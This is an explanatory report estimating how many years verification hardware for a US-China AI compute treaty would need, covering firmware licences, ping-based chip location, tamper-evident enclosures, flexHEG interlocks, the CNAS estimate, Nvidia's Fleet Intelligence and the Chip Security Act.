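# How many years until verification of an AI compute treaty could withstand state attackers

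## What would have to be finished, and against whom

A compute treaty is an agreement between states that limits or sets conditions on the use of large numbers of AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. No such treaty exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey of twenty possible control mechanisms, describes proposals for one as still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage in April 2026. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but did not explain how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The same month, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song et al., 2026), argued that verification would let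 both countries make safety commitments with more confidence that the other was keeping them. Estimates of how long such verification would take to build range from about a year to more than a decade.

### The treaty and its two parties

A treaty could cap the number of operations used to train a single model. It could also require developers to test a new model for specific dangers before releasing it widely, such as how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives this second rule as an example. The paper covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a more modest agreement, closer to traditional arms control. Each state would ensure that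 its advanced AI chips carry unique identifiers, report where the chips are, and keep them in known places such as data centres. The violations that matter under this agreement are large numbers of chips at undeclared sites or without the required features.

A treaty would check chips rather than the models themselves because data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. A big training run needs a building full of hardware and a great deal of electricity, and a supplier can refuse to sell the hardware and an inspector can count it. Rules about high-end AI chips for data centres would also affect little else in the electronics industry. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives their share of all chips produced as less than 0.00025% as of 2023. Checking chips may become less effective, because developers need less computing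 power each year to reach a given level of ability, and Ansari warns that training spread over many sites could make large runs much harder to spot within a decade.

The prover is the state that shows it is complying, and the verifier is the state or international body that checks. In a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be both. The prover's and verifier's interests conflict even when nobody cheats, because the verifier wants to know what the chips did and the prover wants to reveal nothing else about its models, code or customers.

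Baker and colleagues say the verifier must confirm both that a state's declared uses are what the state says they are and that there are no undeclared uses, whether on known chips or in a hidden data centre. Devices attached to known chips cannot find a hidden data centre. The working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* leaves hidden data centres out of its scope and treats them as more a political problem than a technical one. A time estimate for the devices alone therefore covers only part of a treaty's verification.

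### Four pieces of technology

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's basic functions. Many chips accept new firmware only if it carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, so an owner cannot simply load a version that leaves out the check. Firmware updates can also reach chips that customers already own. Firmware protection is weaker against someone who has physical access to the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack in which someone replaces the firmware, then disturbs the voltage at the exact moment the chip verifies the signature, so that the forged version passes.

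A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that keeps code and data separate from the rest of the machine and uses a secret key held in the hardware to sign a record of what ran. A verifier who trusts the key can trust the record without seeing the model. Related features are widely used. iPhones use them to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report cautions that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The reason, according to O'Gara and colleagues, is that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas under a treaty the user is the suspected attacker.

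A tamper-evident device is designed so that any interference leaves traces an inspector can find. The simplest versions are seals and cameras. A more elaborate one is an enclosure with a fine conductive mesh in its walls. The mesh's electrical properties generate the device's secret key. Cutting the wall changes those properties, so the device can no longer produce a valid signature.

A tamper-proof device goes further, because interference either fails or disables it, with no inspector needed. For example, sensors might detect a breach and trigger a capacitor that burns out the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as tamper-evidence with enforcement built in. Tamper-proofing is hard to apply to AI chips because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat and has to exchange data with its neighbours at very high speed, and both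 the heat and the data must pass through the sealed enclosure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this problem as unsolved and adds that there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

### Who is attacking

CNAS classifies the settings in which a check might have to work as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial, and later authors have kept these terms.

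In a minimally adversarial setting, people might evade verification when doing so is easy, but they will not spend much to defeat it. For example, a cloud company might leave a reporting tool switched off but would never hire a laboratory to take its chips apart. Signed firmware and ordinary audits prevent or detect most evasion of this kind.

Covert attackers will spend heavily, but only if they expect to get away with it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests. A state that cheats on a treaty it still claims to honour is also a covert attacker.

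An openly adversarial attacker does not mind being caught. A state might announce that it is leaving the treaty, send the inspectors home and have thousands of engineers strip the monitoring hardware off its chips.

A covert attacker is much easier to defend against because it has to avoid detection. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. Random inspection can raise that chance quickly. Suppose a state has tampered with 5% of its chips and inspectors examine 100 chosen at random. If an examination always reveals tampering, the chance that all 100 look clean is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But this result depends heavily on the quality of the seals. If an examination reveals only one in ten cases of tampering, the chance of catching the state falls from over 99% to about 39%.

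Two complications weaken the argument. A state can rehearse its attack in secret on copies of the equipment and wait to use it until it works reliably. It may also be unclear whether a failed check was caused by cheating or a malfunction. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a cheat can blame a malfunction, while a verifier who treats every fault as a violation will soon wreck the agreement. The prover and verifier would have to learn the normal error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate anything above it.

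### Why a state is the hardest case

A company that cheats has to keep the secret among a few trusted employees, any of whom might report it. Petrie and Aarne think a state could assign hundreds of specialists to the same task, since its security services already do this kind of covert work. The state also controls the building, so it decides who enters and when.

A state attacker's laboratories can open a chip, probe its circuits and rewire them with a focused ion beam. Ansari considers this less alarming than it sounds because each chip must be attacked individually, and nobody could afford to do that to thousands. The greater danger is in the supply chain, where a state that controls or infiltrates the chip's design, packaging or factory can plant a single hidden flaw that appears in an entire production run. Finding such a flaw afterwards may be close to impossible. Researchers have built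 one by changing only the chemical impurities that govern how transistors behave, which added no circuitry and left almost nothing visible under an electron microscope. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available defences from design through manufacture and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection.

States may also insist on helping to design the verification hardware, which would give them a chance to weaken it. They have a legitimate reason to insist, because a rival's monitoring chip could spy on a data centre or sabotage it. Neither side can therefore safely accept the other's chips on trust, and it is much harder to make a device that satisfies both sides than one that satisfies only one.

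### From an idea to a working regime

Designers first have to decide what the device measures and which attacks it must survive. They then build a prototype to test whether the device works on real AI hardware without slowing it down or overheating it. Next, a red team of hired experts tries to break the system before anyone relies on it. When they succeed, the designers have to revise the design, so it is hard to predict how long this stage will take. The last steps are to manufacture the device, with safeguards against sabotage in the factory, and to install it across all the chips the treaty covers.

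Much of the technology is still at an early stage. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that, until research had made substantial progress, states could probably get around both on-chip mechanisms (checks built into the AI chip) and off-chip mechanisms (separate devices placed around it). Ansari found in 2026 that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, were among the least mature.

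Installing verification features can take longer than inventing them. Chips made without these features do not gain them when a new model goes on sale, and the stock of such chips keeps growing. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a new generation of chips takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old one in frontier AI work. A retrofit, meaning verification hardware added to existing chips or servers, avoids most of that wait but may be easier for an attacker to detach.

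### Three finish lines

"Ready" can therefore mean several things, and the number of years depends on which one an analyst has in mind. Three finish lines cover most of the range:

1. Cooperative: the check works if nobody attacks it hard.
2. Inspected: the check catches covert tampering, provided that inspectors may visit.
3. Uninspected: the check holds against a state that lets no inspectors in.

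Writers disagree about which of these a treaty needs. Ansari argues for the inspected line, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for evidence of cheating but cannot shut down a reactor remotely. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls for a stricter standard, under which there is no technically viable way to bypass the hardware's check, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne offer the most useful distinction, which is based on the treaty's aim. Tamper-evidence is enough to verify what a state has done with its chips, but the chips must disable themselves if the treaty is to stop a state from breaking the rules after it leaves. A treaty that only has to expose cheating in time for others to respond therefore needs only the inspected line.

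A counter that records how many operations a chip has performed illustrates how far apart the standards can be. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already contains performance counters, which its designers intended for debugging. An update could give existing chips firmware that signs and reports the readings. If engineers need a year to write and test that firmware, the counter is a year away by the cooperative standard.

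For the inspected line, the same counter needs a seal that a red team has failed to defeat, a factory to produce the seals, and inspectors with agreed rights of entry. Three or four years is a reasonable guess. For the uninspected line, the counter has to sit inside a chip that destroys itself when someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding a hardware change to all the leading chip designs takes one to four years. If it takes four, the total is about ten years, including almost four more for the new chips to displace the old and two for rounds of attack and redesign. The allowances for firmware, seals and redesign are invented for illustration. But two analysts could accept every figure here, and one could still report that the counter is one year away while the other reports ten.

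## The 2024 CNAS estimate, and what has happened to its first stage

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 CNAS paper by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, estimated that the main engineering work for secure verification hardware would take 18 months to four years. Almost three years have passed, so we can now compare the first part of their plan with what chipmakers and governments have done.

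### What the estimate covers

CNAS was thinking mainly of export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, smugglers get around the restrictions, and a chip that checked its own authorisation would make smuggling less useful. Treaty verification was a later use for the same hardware. The plan had three stages, which correspond roughly to the three attacker settings:

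1. **Firmware.** Chipmakers issue an update that relies on security features already in the chip. This suits a minimally adversarial setting, and CNAS recommended it as an extra precaution for exports to places where smuggling is common. In the most optimistic case it takes months.
2. **Tamper-evident devices.** These suit a covertly adversarial setting, provided that inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware.
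3. **Tamper-proof devices.** Later generations of chips resist an openly adversarial attacker, which makes inspections less necessary.

All three stages lead towards a hardened security module on every high-end data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, it had a current operating licence. The manufacturer could therefore fix flaws after selling the chip, and the owner could not refuse the security patch.

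CNAS thought that existing chips already had some of these parts and that most of the others could probably be developed with moderate effort. The estimate of 18 months to four years is for physical security, which was the hard part. It covers tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing together, and the report's summary does not divide the time between them.

Later writers also quote a longer range from the CNAS report, four to eight years, for a fully tamper-proof chip. The shorter range is probably for security that is adequate in some settings, such as where inspectors can visit, and the longer one for an ideal chip that could withstand a state working on it openly. If so, the shorter range is closest to the inspected finish line and the longer range to the uninspected one.

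Both ranges cover only development, not the years new chips take to replace old ones, and both assume that the leading chip firms do the work willingly. CNAS did not expect the firms to volunteer. It proposed that the US government promise them future access to export markets if they built in specified security features, and that an executive order set up a working group to get the features into all export-controlled chips.

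CNAS's estimates of 18 months and four years assume committed engineering, so both periods start when the firms begin work. Counted from publication instead, the first ended in July 2025 and the second will end in January 2028. The estimate for the later stages is hard to prove wrong while nobody is making the effort it assumes. The firmware stage is easier to judge because it needs no new hardware.

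### How an operating licence works

An operating licence is a signed permission that expires, and the chip works only while it has a valid one. CNAS compares it to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and notes that some companies already license hardware this way.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out the exchange in detail. Petrie's version puts the check into dedicated circuits, but firmware can follow the same steps:

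1. The chip generates a large random number, and its owner passes the number to whoever issues licences, such as the manufacturer or a regulator.
2. If the issuer is content for the chip to keep running, it signs that number with a private key. The signed number is the licence.
3. The chip uses the matching public key to check the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which is zero whenever the chip powers on.
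5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the chip refuses to run.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. If the number is 128 bits long, the chance that a new request matches any of several trillion earlier licences is negligible.

Expiry matters because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded building with no internet connection. With a licence that expires, the issuer only has to stop renewing it. If each licence covers a week of normal use, a smuggled chip stops within about a week of its last renewal, wherever it is. Very short licences would stop smuggled chips sooner, but an ordinary network failure could then shut down a legitimate data centre. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore communications or deliver new licences by another route.

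A treaty would raise the question of who holds the signing key. Petrie suggests that several independent parties might have to approve each licence, and mentions the members of an international agreement as possible issuers. If the United States and China both had to sign, each could shut down the other's data centres by refusing. Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. A government might reasonably consider these risks worse than the cheating that the licences were meant to prevent.

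A basic licence also provides no information about what the chip is computing. It could help enforce a rule after another method had found a violation, or give states a reason to admit inspectors, but it could not show that a training run stayed under a cap.

### How a signal's travel time limits where a chip can be

Location checks are the other main use of firmware in this first stage. The most promising kind relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its own secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip.

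Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of a signal's round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and about 17 even in a straight line at the speed of light in a vacuum.

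A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be 3,000 kilometres away, or it could be in Singapore on a congested network. Time spent signing the reply also makes the estimate less precise. If signing takes 2 of the 6 milliseconds and the server's calculation doesn't subtract them, the distance limit comes out as 600 kilometres instead of 400. A cheater can add delay to make a chip appear farther away, but cannot make it appear closer. The method therefore works best with a trusted server near every place where chips are supposed to be.

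The signature prevents a decoy computer in Singapore from responding in place of a chip in Shenzhen, as long as the secret key stays inside the chip. This gives the method an advantage over satellite positioning. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and still precise enough for export controls. It also found that a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap in the near future. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* similarly lists checks that could be working in about a year.

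The method would have to meet a higher standard under a treaty. An export-control official wants to know whether a chip has left Malaysia for China, while a treaty inspector may want to know whether it has moved from a declared data centre to a secret one 50 kilometres away. That distance changes the signal's round-trip time by half a millisecond, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. The state being checked may also control the network that carries the signals.

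### What Nvidia has shipped

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, 23 months after the CNAS report. Customers can use it to track their chips' performance across data centres, and it could indicate which country the chips are in. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Nvidia confirmed this but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

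Nvidia went further in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia required cloud providers in the region to join a monitoring programme to get official partner status. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) On 30 November, Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

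The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that the US Commerce Department can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It combines data from the servers with the delay in their communications. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

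This is about half of the first CNAS stage. Nvidia now has a working system that reports where chips are, and some customers have to use it. CNAS also wanted the chip to stop working when its licence lapsed, which a monitoring tool does not do. Nvidia also decides which customers the requirement covers. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) argues that December's congressional hearings on Nvidia showed the danger of leaving export-control enforcement to private companies.

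The delay seems to have had little to do with engineering. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who worked on the technical questions with Nvidia, recalls its representatives saying, "yeah, of course we can do this." His account would be weak evidence by itself, because he cosponsors the tracking bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision a few weeks later to impose location checks on its own customers makes it much more believable.

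### The Chip Security Act

Foster cosponsored the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. Commerce could therefore carry out the law without any firmware changes.

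The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares its deadlines with the original ones. Rehman has no legal training, but quotes the main provisions directly:

| Provision | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exported chips need a basic security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
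| Commerce sets rules for reporting suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it considers appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which nearly always becomes law, and expected to release the defence bill's final text that month. The chip bill's political prospects had improved after a spying scandal involving Nvidia. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports.

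If the March version became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027, almost four years after CNAS described a stage that might take months. Stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, if Commerce required them at all. Commerce could act before these deadlines, but they show roughly how much time legislation can add to a technically simple measure.

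A separate change may help sooner. According to McGuire, on 16 November the US administration began requiring a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. CNAS had proposed linking a chip's operating licence to the terms of its export licence for chips sent to countries like these, from which smugglers may move them on. Commerce could now attach such a condition to more export licences.

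The Act's main limitation for a treaty is that it applies only to chips that leave the United States or move within and between foreign countries. It would impose no requirements on chips in American data centres, and it cannot regulate chips that Chinese companies design and make for use at home. Those are the two groups that a treaty between the United States and China would most need to verify.

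Rehman points out two further weaknesses in the bill. It calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrived. The bill also allows but does not require Commerce to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Such a record would be valuable later because treaty inspectors need to know how many chips there should be before looking for missing ones.

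### How reliable tracking is, and what it costs

*Tracking AI Chips*, a paper by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examines the available tracking methods. In October 2026, Tavenner interviewed Feldgoise about the findings for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). One estimate is that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, although researchers know only about detected cases and have to guess at the rest.

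CSET compared five types of method: physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and the timing method described above, which CSET calls ping-based location verification. CSET judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others all failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

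CSET compared the costs of the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and calculating how many diverted chips each would find per dollar. Physical inspections did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET therefore prefers pings as the main method, with inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. It warns, however, that pings have serious limitations.

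The result holds across 10 million scenarios, but all of them concern the same task, finding chips that have moved. Pings are bound to look good at this because a server can check thousands of chips without a site visit. An inspector can also look for broken seals, unfamiliar wiring and unregistered machines. A treaty would depend on those observations, but the comparison gives them no value because it counts only diverted chips.

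CSET also expects only modest results from tracking. It would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, which would deter some of them, though CSET says nobody can know how many. That standard is sensible for a law enforcement agency, which can do useful work while missing many offenders, but a treaty partner needs a stricter one. A check that misses 30% of diverted chips can still break up smuggling rings, but the missed chips may be enough for a secret training run.

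### Why firmware does not stop a state

Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware licence as the fastest way to give chips an off-switch. That approach is weak because the off-switch depends on a single check in one place. An attacker who defeats the check controls the whole chip, and if the attack exploits a design flaw, it may work on every chip of that model.

Physical attacks have broken commercial secure hardware, and *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) describes current trusted execution environments as insecure against them. Such attacks could let a state hide where a chip is, as well as run it without permission. If the state extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, another computer can use that key to answer location checks while the chip works elsewhere. The verifier would still receive valid signatures as quickly as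 expected.

Signed firmware is also trustworthy only if the manufacturer is independent of the chip's owner. Nvidia is independent of a Malaysian cloud company that buys its chips, but under a treaty, the inspected state may have legal power over the manufacturer. China could order a domestic chipmaker to sign firmware that reports false readings, and Chinese officials would worry that Washington might do the same with Nvidia. No improvement in the chip's physical security would solve this, because the false firmware would carry a genuine signature. Both sides would need to inspect the firmware and agree on who may sign it.

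In a treaty's early years, firmware could still help by counting chips, reporting rough locations and making small-scale cheating harder, while the treaty relied mainly on inspectors. But nearly all the progress Nvidia and Congress have made since 2024 is towards verification that works when the parties cooperate. It has not shown whether CNAS was right about how long tamper-evident or tamper-proof hardware would take.

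### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to remove the single point of failure. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", and each block would run the licence exchange separately, with its own random number and allowance. Every block would also perform a simple but essential task for the chip, such as part of an addition or routing data between areas. When a block's allowance ran out, it would stop doing that task and the chip's calculations would go wrong.

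Petrie's design makes the attacker's job harder than the defender's, the reverse of the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker needs only one success. Disabling one block achieves almost nothing, so the attacker has to get past thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits they control, then repeat the work on every chip. The design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so it can tolerate an attack that unlocks a few chips at great expense.

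The blocks would take up very little space. The largest part of each is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, a block has fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. The main version also stores no secrets, because it needs only a public key to check a licence. An attacker who read out the entire chip still could not forge a licence.

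The public key would be part of the circuit, so an owner could not replace it, but neither could the manufacturer if someone broke the cryptography. McGuire notes that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. Petrie's answer is to mix several kinds of block on the same chip, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography.

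A block without cryptography would share a long secret with the licence issuer. Suppose the secret has 10,000 bits and each licence reveals 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, or about five years of roughly monthly renewals, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret. About 25 of the next 50 bits would still be unknown, leaving 2^25, or around 34 million, possible answers. If the block accepts one guess per second, trying them all takes about a year. This is much weaker than ordinary cryptography, but it would still work if ordinary cryptography were broken.

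Petrie's design would greatly strengthen enforcement against a state that leaves a treaty. Once the other parties stopped issuing licences, the state would have to defeat the blocks on a great many chips before it could use them at scale. The primary attacker in the paper is a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion, and a state that openly attacks its own chips is the "ambitious" case. The design is still a proposal, and Petrie infers its resistance to either attacker from the number of blocks, not from tests on real chips.

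Several practical problems remain. Thousands of extra circuits would complicate the chip's layout, and a fault in them could shut down legitimate users' chips. Each renewal would send about 10 kilobytes out of the data centre, which a security agency might suspect of containing stolen information. Other states would need to audit the design and take apart a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes. The blocks would also not record what the chip had computed. Petrie suggests that later versions could keep such a record or accept licences only for approved workloads. Either change would make the blocks considerably more useful for verification.

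Petrie describes the blocks as suitable for the next generation of AI chips but gives no shipping date, and says that hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture. The best available guide is Petrie and Aarne's estimate that a hardware change takes one to four years. If the chipmakers started at the beginning of 2027, they would finish between early 2028 and early 2031. These dates allow no time for attacking the hardware and redesigning it, and they assume that companies that opposed compulsory location tracking in 2026 would agree to build an off-switch into their most valuable products.

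## Secure processors in sealed enclosures: two to eight years

A cap on training runs needs a record of what each chip has computed, which Petrie's off-switch would not keep. The most detailed proposal for producing one is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple, a researcher at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), conceived it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) presented an interim design. ARIA then commissioned a three-part report, published in April 2025. Its technical part, by Petrie and Aarne, gives estimates from two years to almost eight.

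### The processor and the enclosure

A flexHEG adds a guarantee processor and an enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that monitors the AI chip's work and signs statements about it. The enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If sensors in the enclosure detect a break-in, a separate circuit erases the secret key that the processor signs with, so the device can no longer produce valid statements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the circuit could also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. In its design, the circuit is independent of the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

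A separate processor is easier to trust than security features built into the AI chip. Nvidia is unlikely to publish the full design of its GPUs, but a small processor can be open source without giving away trade secrets. American and Chinese engineers could then both examine its design and compare it with finished samples.

The guarantee is flexible because the parties can change the checks by updating the processor's firmware. Each update would need signatures from an agreed number of parties, such as four out of five, so no single government could change the checks on its own. Like the security module that CNAS proposed, the device could stop the AI chip if the chip's owner failed to install an update within, say, three months.

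Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor on the only route by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. They call a component in this position an interlock. It can monitor everything that goes in and out of the chip without relying on the chip's own reports, and it can encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure.

The computing power needed for encryption depends heavily on where the interlock sits. One group of researchers roughly estimates that encrypting all the traffic between an H100 and its own memory would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's own. Encrypting the fast links between neighbouring chips would take about 3%, and encrypting the slower connection to the wider network about 0.5%. The researchers guess that data-centre owners would ordinarily accept a cost increase of 1 or 2%, and perhaps 5% if regulations required it.

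The network card is an attractive place for the interlock because it already handles traffic between servers, and a company can replace it without redesigning the AI chip. Amazon, for example, already fits its own network cards to Nvidia systems. But the card has to read the AI chip's memory through a side connection, and a sophisticated attacker may be able to feed it false readings.

### Counting operations across a cluster

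Suppose a treaty limits each model to 10^26 operations. A developer could break the limit by describing one huge training run as several unrelated smaller ones. To prevent this, the interlocks have to keep track of which chips contributed to which results. Petrie and Aarne's method works as follows:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again, which clears any data left in its memory.
2. Each interlock creates a new identification number for the session and sets its chip's count to zero.
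3. When a chip sends data to another chip, its interlock attaches a log. The log lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with the number of operations each has done.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already listed, the interlock keeps the higher of the two counts.
5. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the interlock signs a certificate based on the log. The certificate can give the total or simply confirm that it is below the limit.

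The log lists chips separately to avoid double counting. For example, chip A might do 2,000 operations and send the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, chip B would report 3,000, and chip A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, chip A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. The log for a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small enough to send often, since chips in large training runs routinely exchange gigabytes.

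A developer could still cheat by stopping at the limit, saving the partly trained model and loading it into a new session disguised as training data. The interlock would therefore record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that enters the cluster, so that an auditor could later check that the data matching each hash was genuine training data. Alternatively, the interlock could accept only data whose hash had been on a public record for at least three months. A developer who wanted to reach 10^27 operations under a 10^26 limit would then need ten consecutive runs, and the waits between them would total more than two years.

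All of this depends on an accurate count from each chip. The interlock could take the count from the chip's performance counters, the instructions sent to it or its power consumption, but an attacker might falsify any of these. The guarantee processor could therefore repeat a random sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne want it to be as fast as one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so it could recheck about 0.5% of the work. If an attacker falsified 1,000 calculations, and rechecking a false one always exposed it, the attacker's chance of escaping detection would be (191/192)^1000, or about 0.5%.

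Counting operations is one of the easier checks. It is harder to tell from a chip's activity whether a developer is using a particular training method or ran a safety test properly. Some questions are beyond any such device. A flexHEG might show that a model searched a computer system for security flaws, but not whether the model's owner planned to fix or exploit them.

### Why the enclosure is difficult

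Anyone who extracts the signing key can produce false certificates, so the counting method is only as secure as the enclosure that protects the key. Companies have sold tamper-resistant enclosures for decades, mostly for small cryptographic devices. In April 2025, four products held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, and they find it hard to estimate what each break-in would cost.

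An AI data centre also needs frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, almost nine times a day. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. If technicians have to open enclosures this often, a state can disguise tampering as maintenance.

Designers could put an enclosure around a whole rack of servers, with spare chips inside so that the rack kept working after a few failures. This would be quicker to develop than a small enclosure for each type of chip, which has to fit closely around the chip's cooling system and wiring. But a larger enclosure has more surface to attack, and a single successful break-in exposes every chip in it.

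Petrie and Aarne's development plan uses an enclosure that only reveals tampering, with seals, locks and cameras. They treat an enclosure that could defeat an openly hostile state as a possible separate project. They give no time estimate for it and suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security are better able to judge whether it is feasible.

### How the estimates work

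The plan has four projects, which an outside group could carry out for between $10 million and $100 million:

| Project | What it would produce | Labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enclosure | A way to make tampering evident in existing data centres | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | A review of existing network cards and a new open-source processor design | 12–44 person-years |
| Record of the computation | A language for describing what the chips did, and methods to check the description | About 24 person-years |
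| Automatic checks | Programs that decide whether the record complies with a rule | 4 person-years for basic rules, at least 10 more for complicated ones |

The total is between 42 and about 92 person-years. If a team of 30 could divide the work perfectly, it would finish in roughly one and a half to three years. But the later projects depend on the earlier ones, and engineers then have to make the four results work together on real hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that deployment through a firmware update or a retrofit could happen within two to four years if this integration is straightforward.

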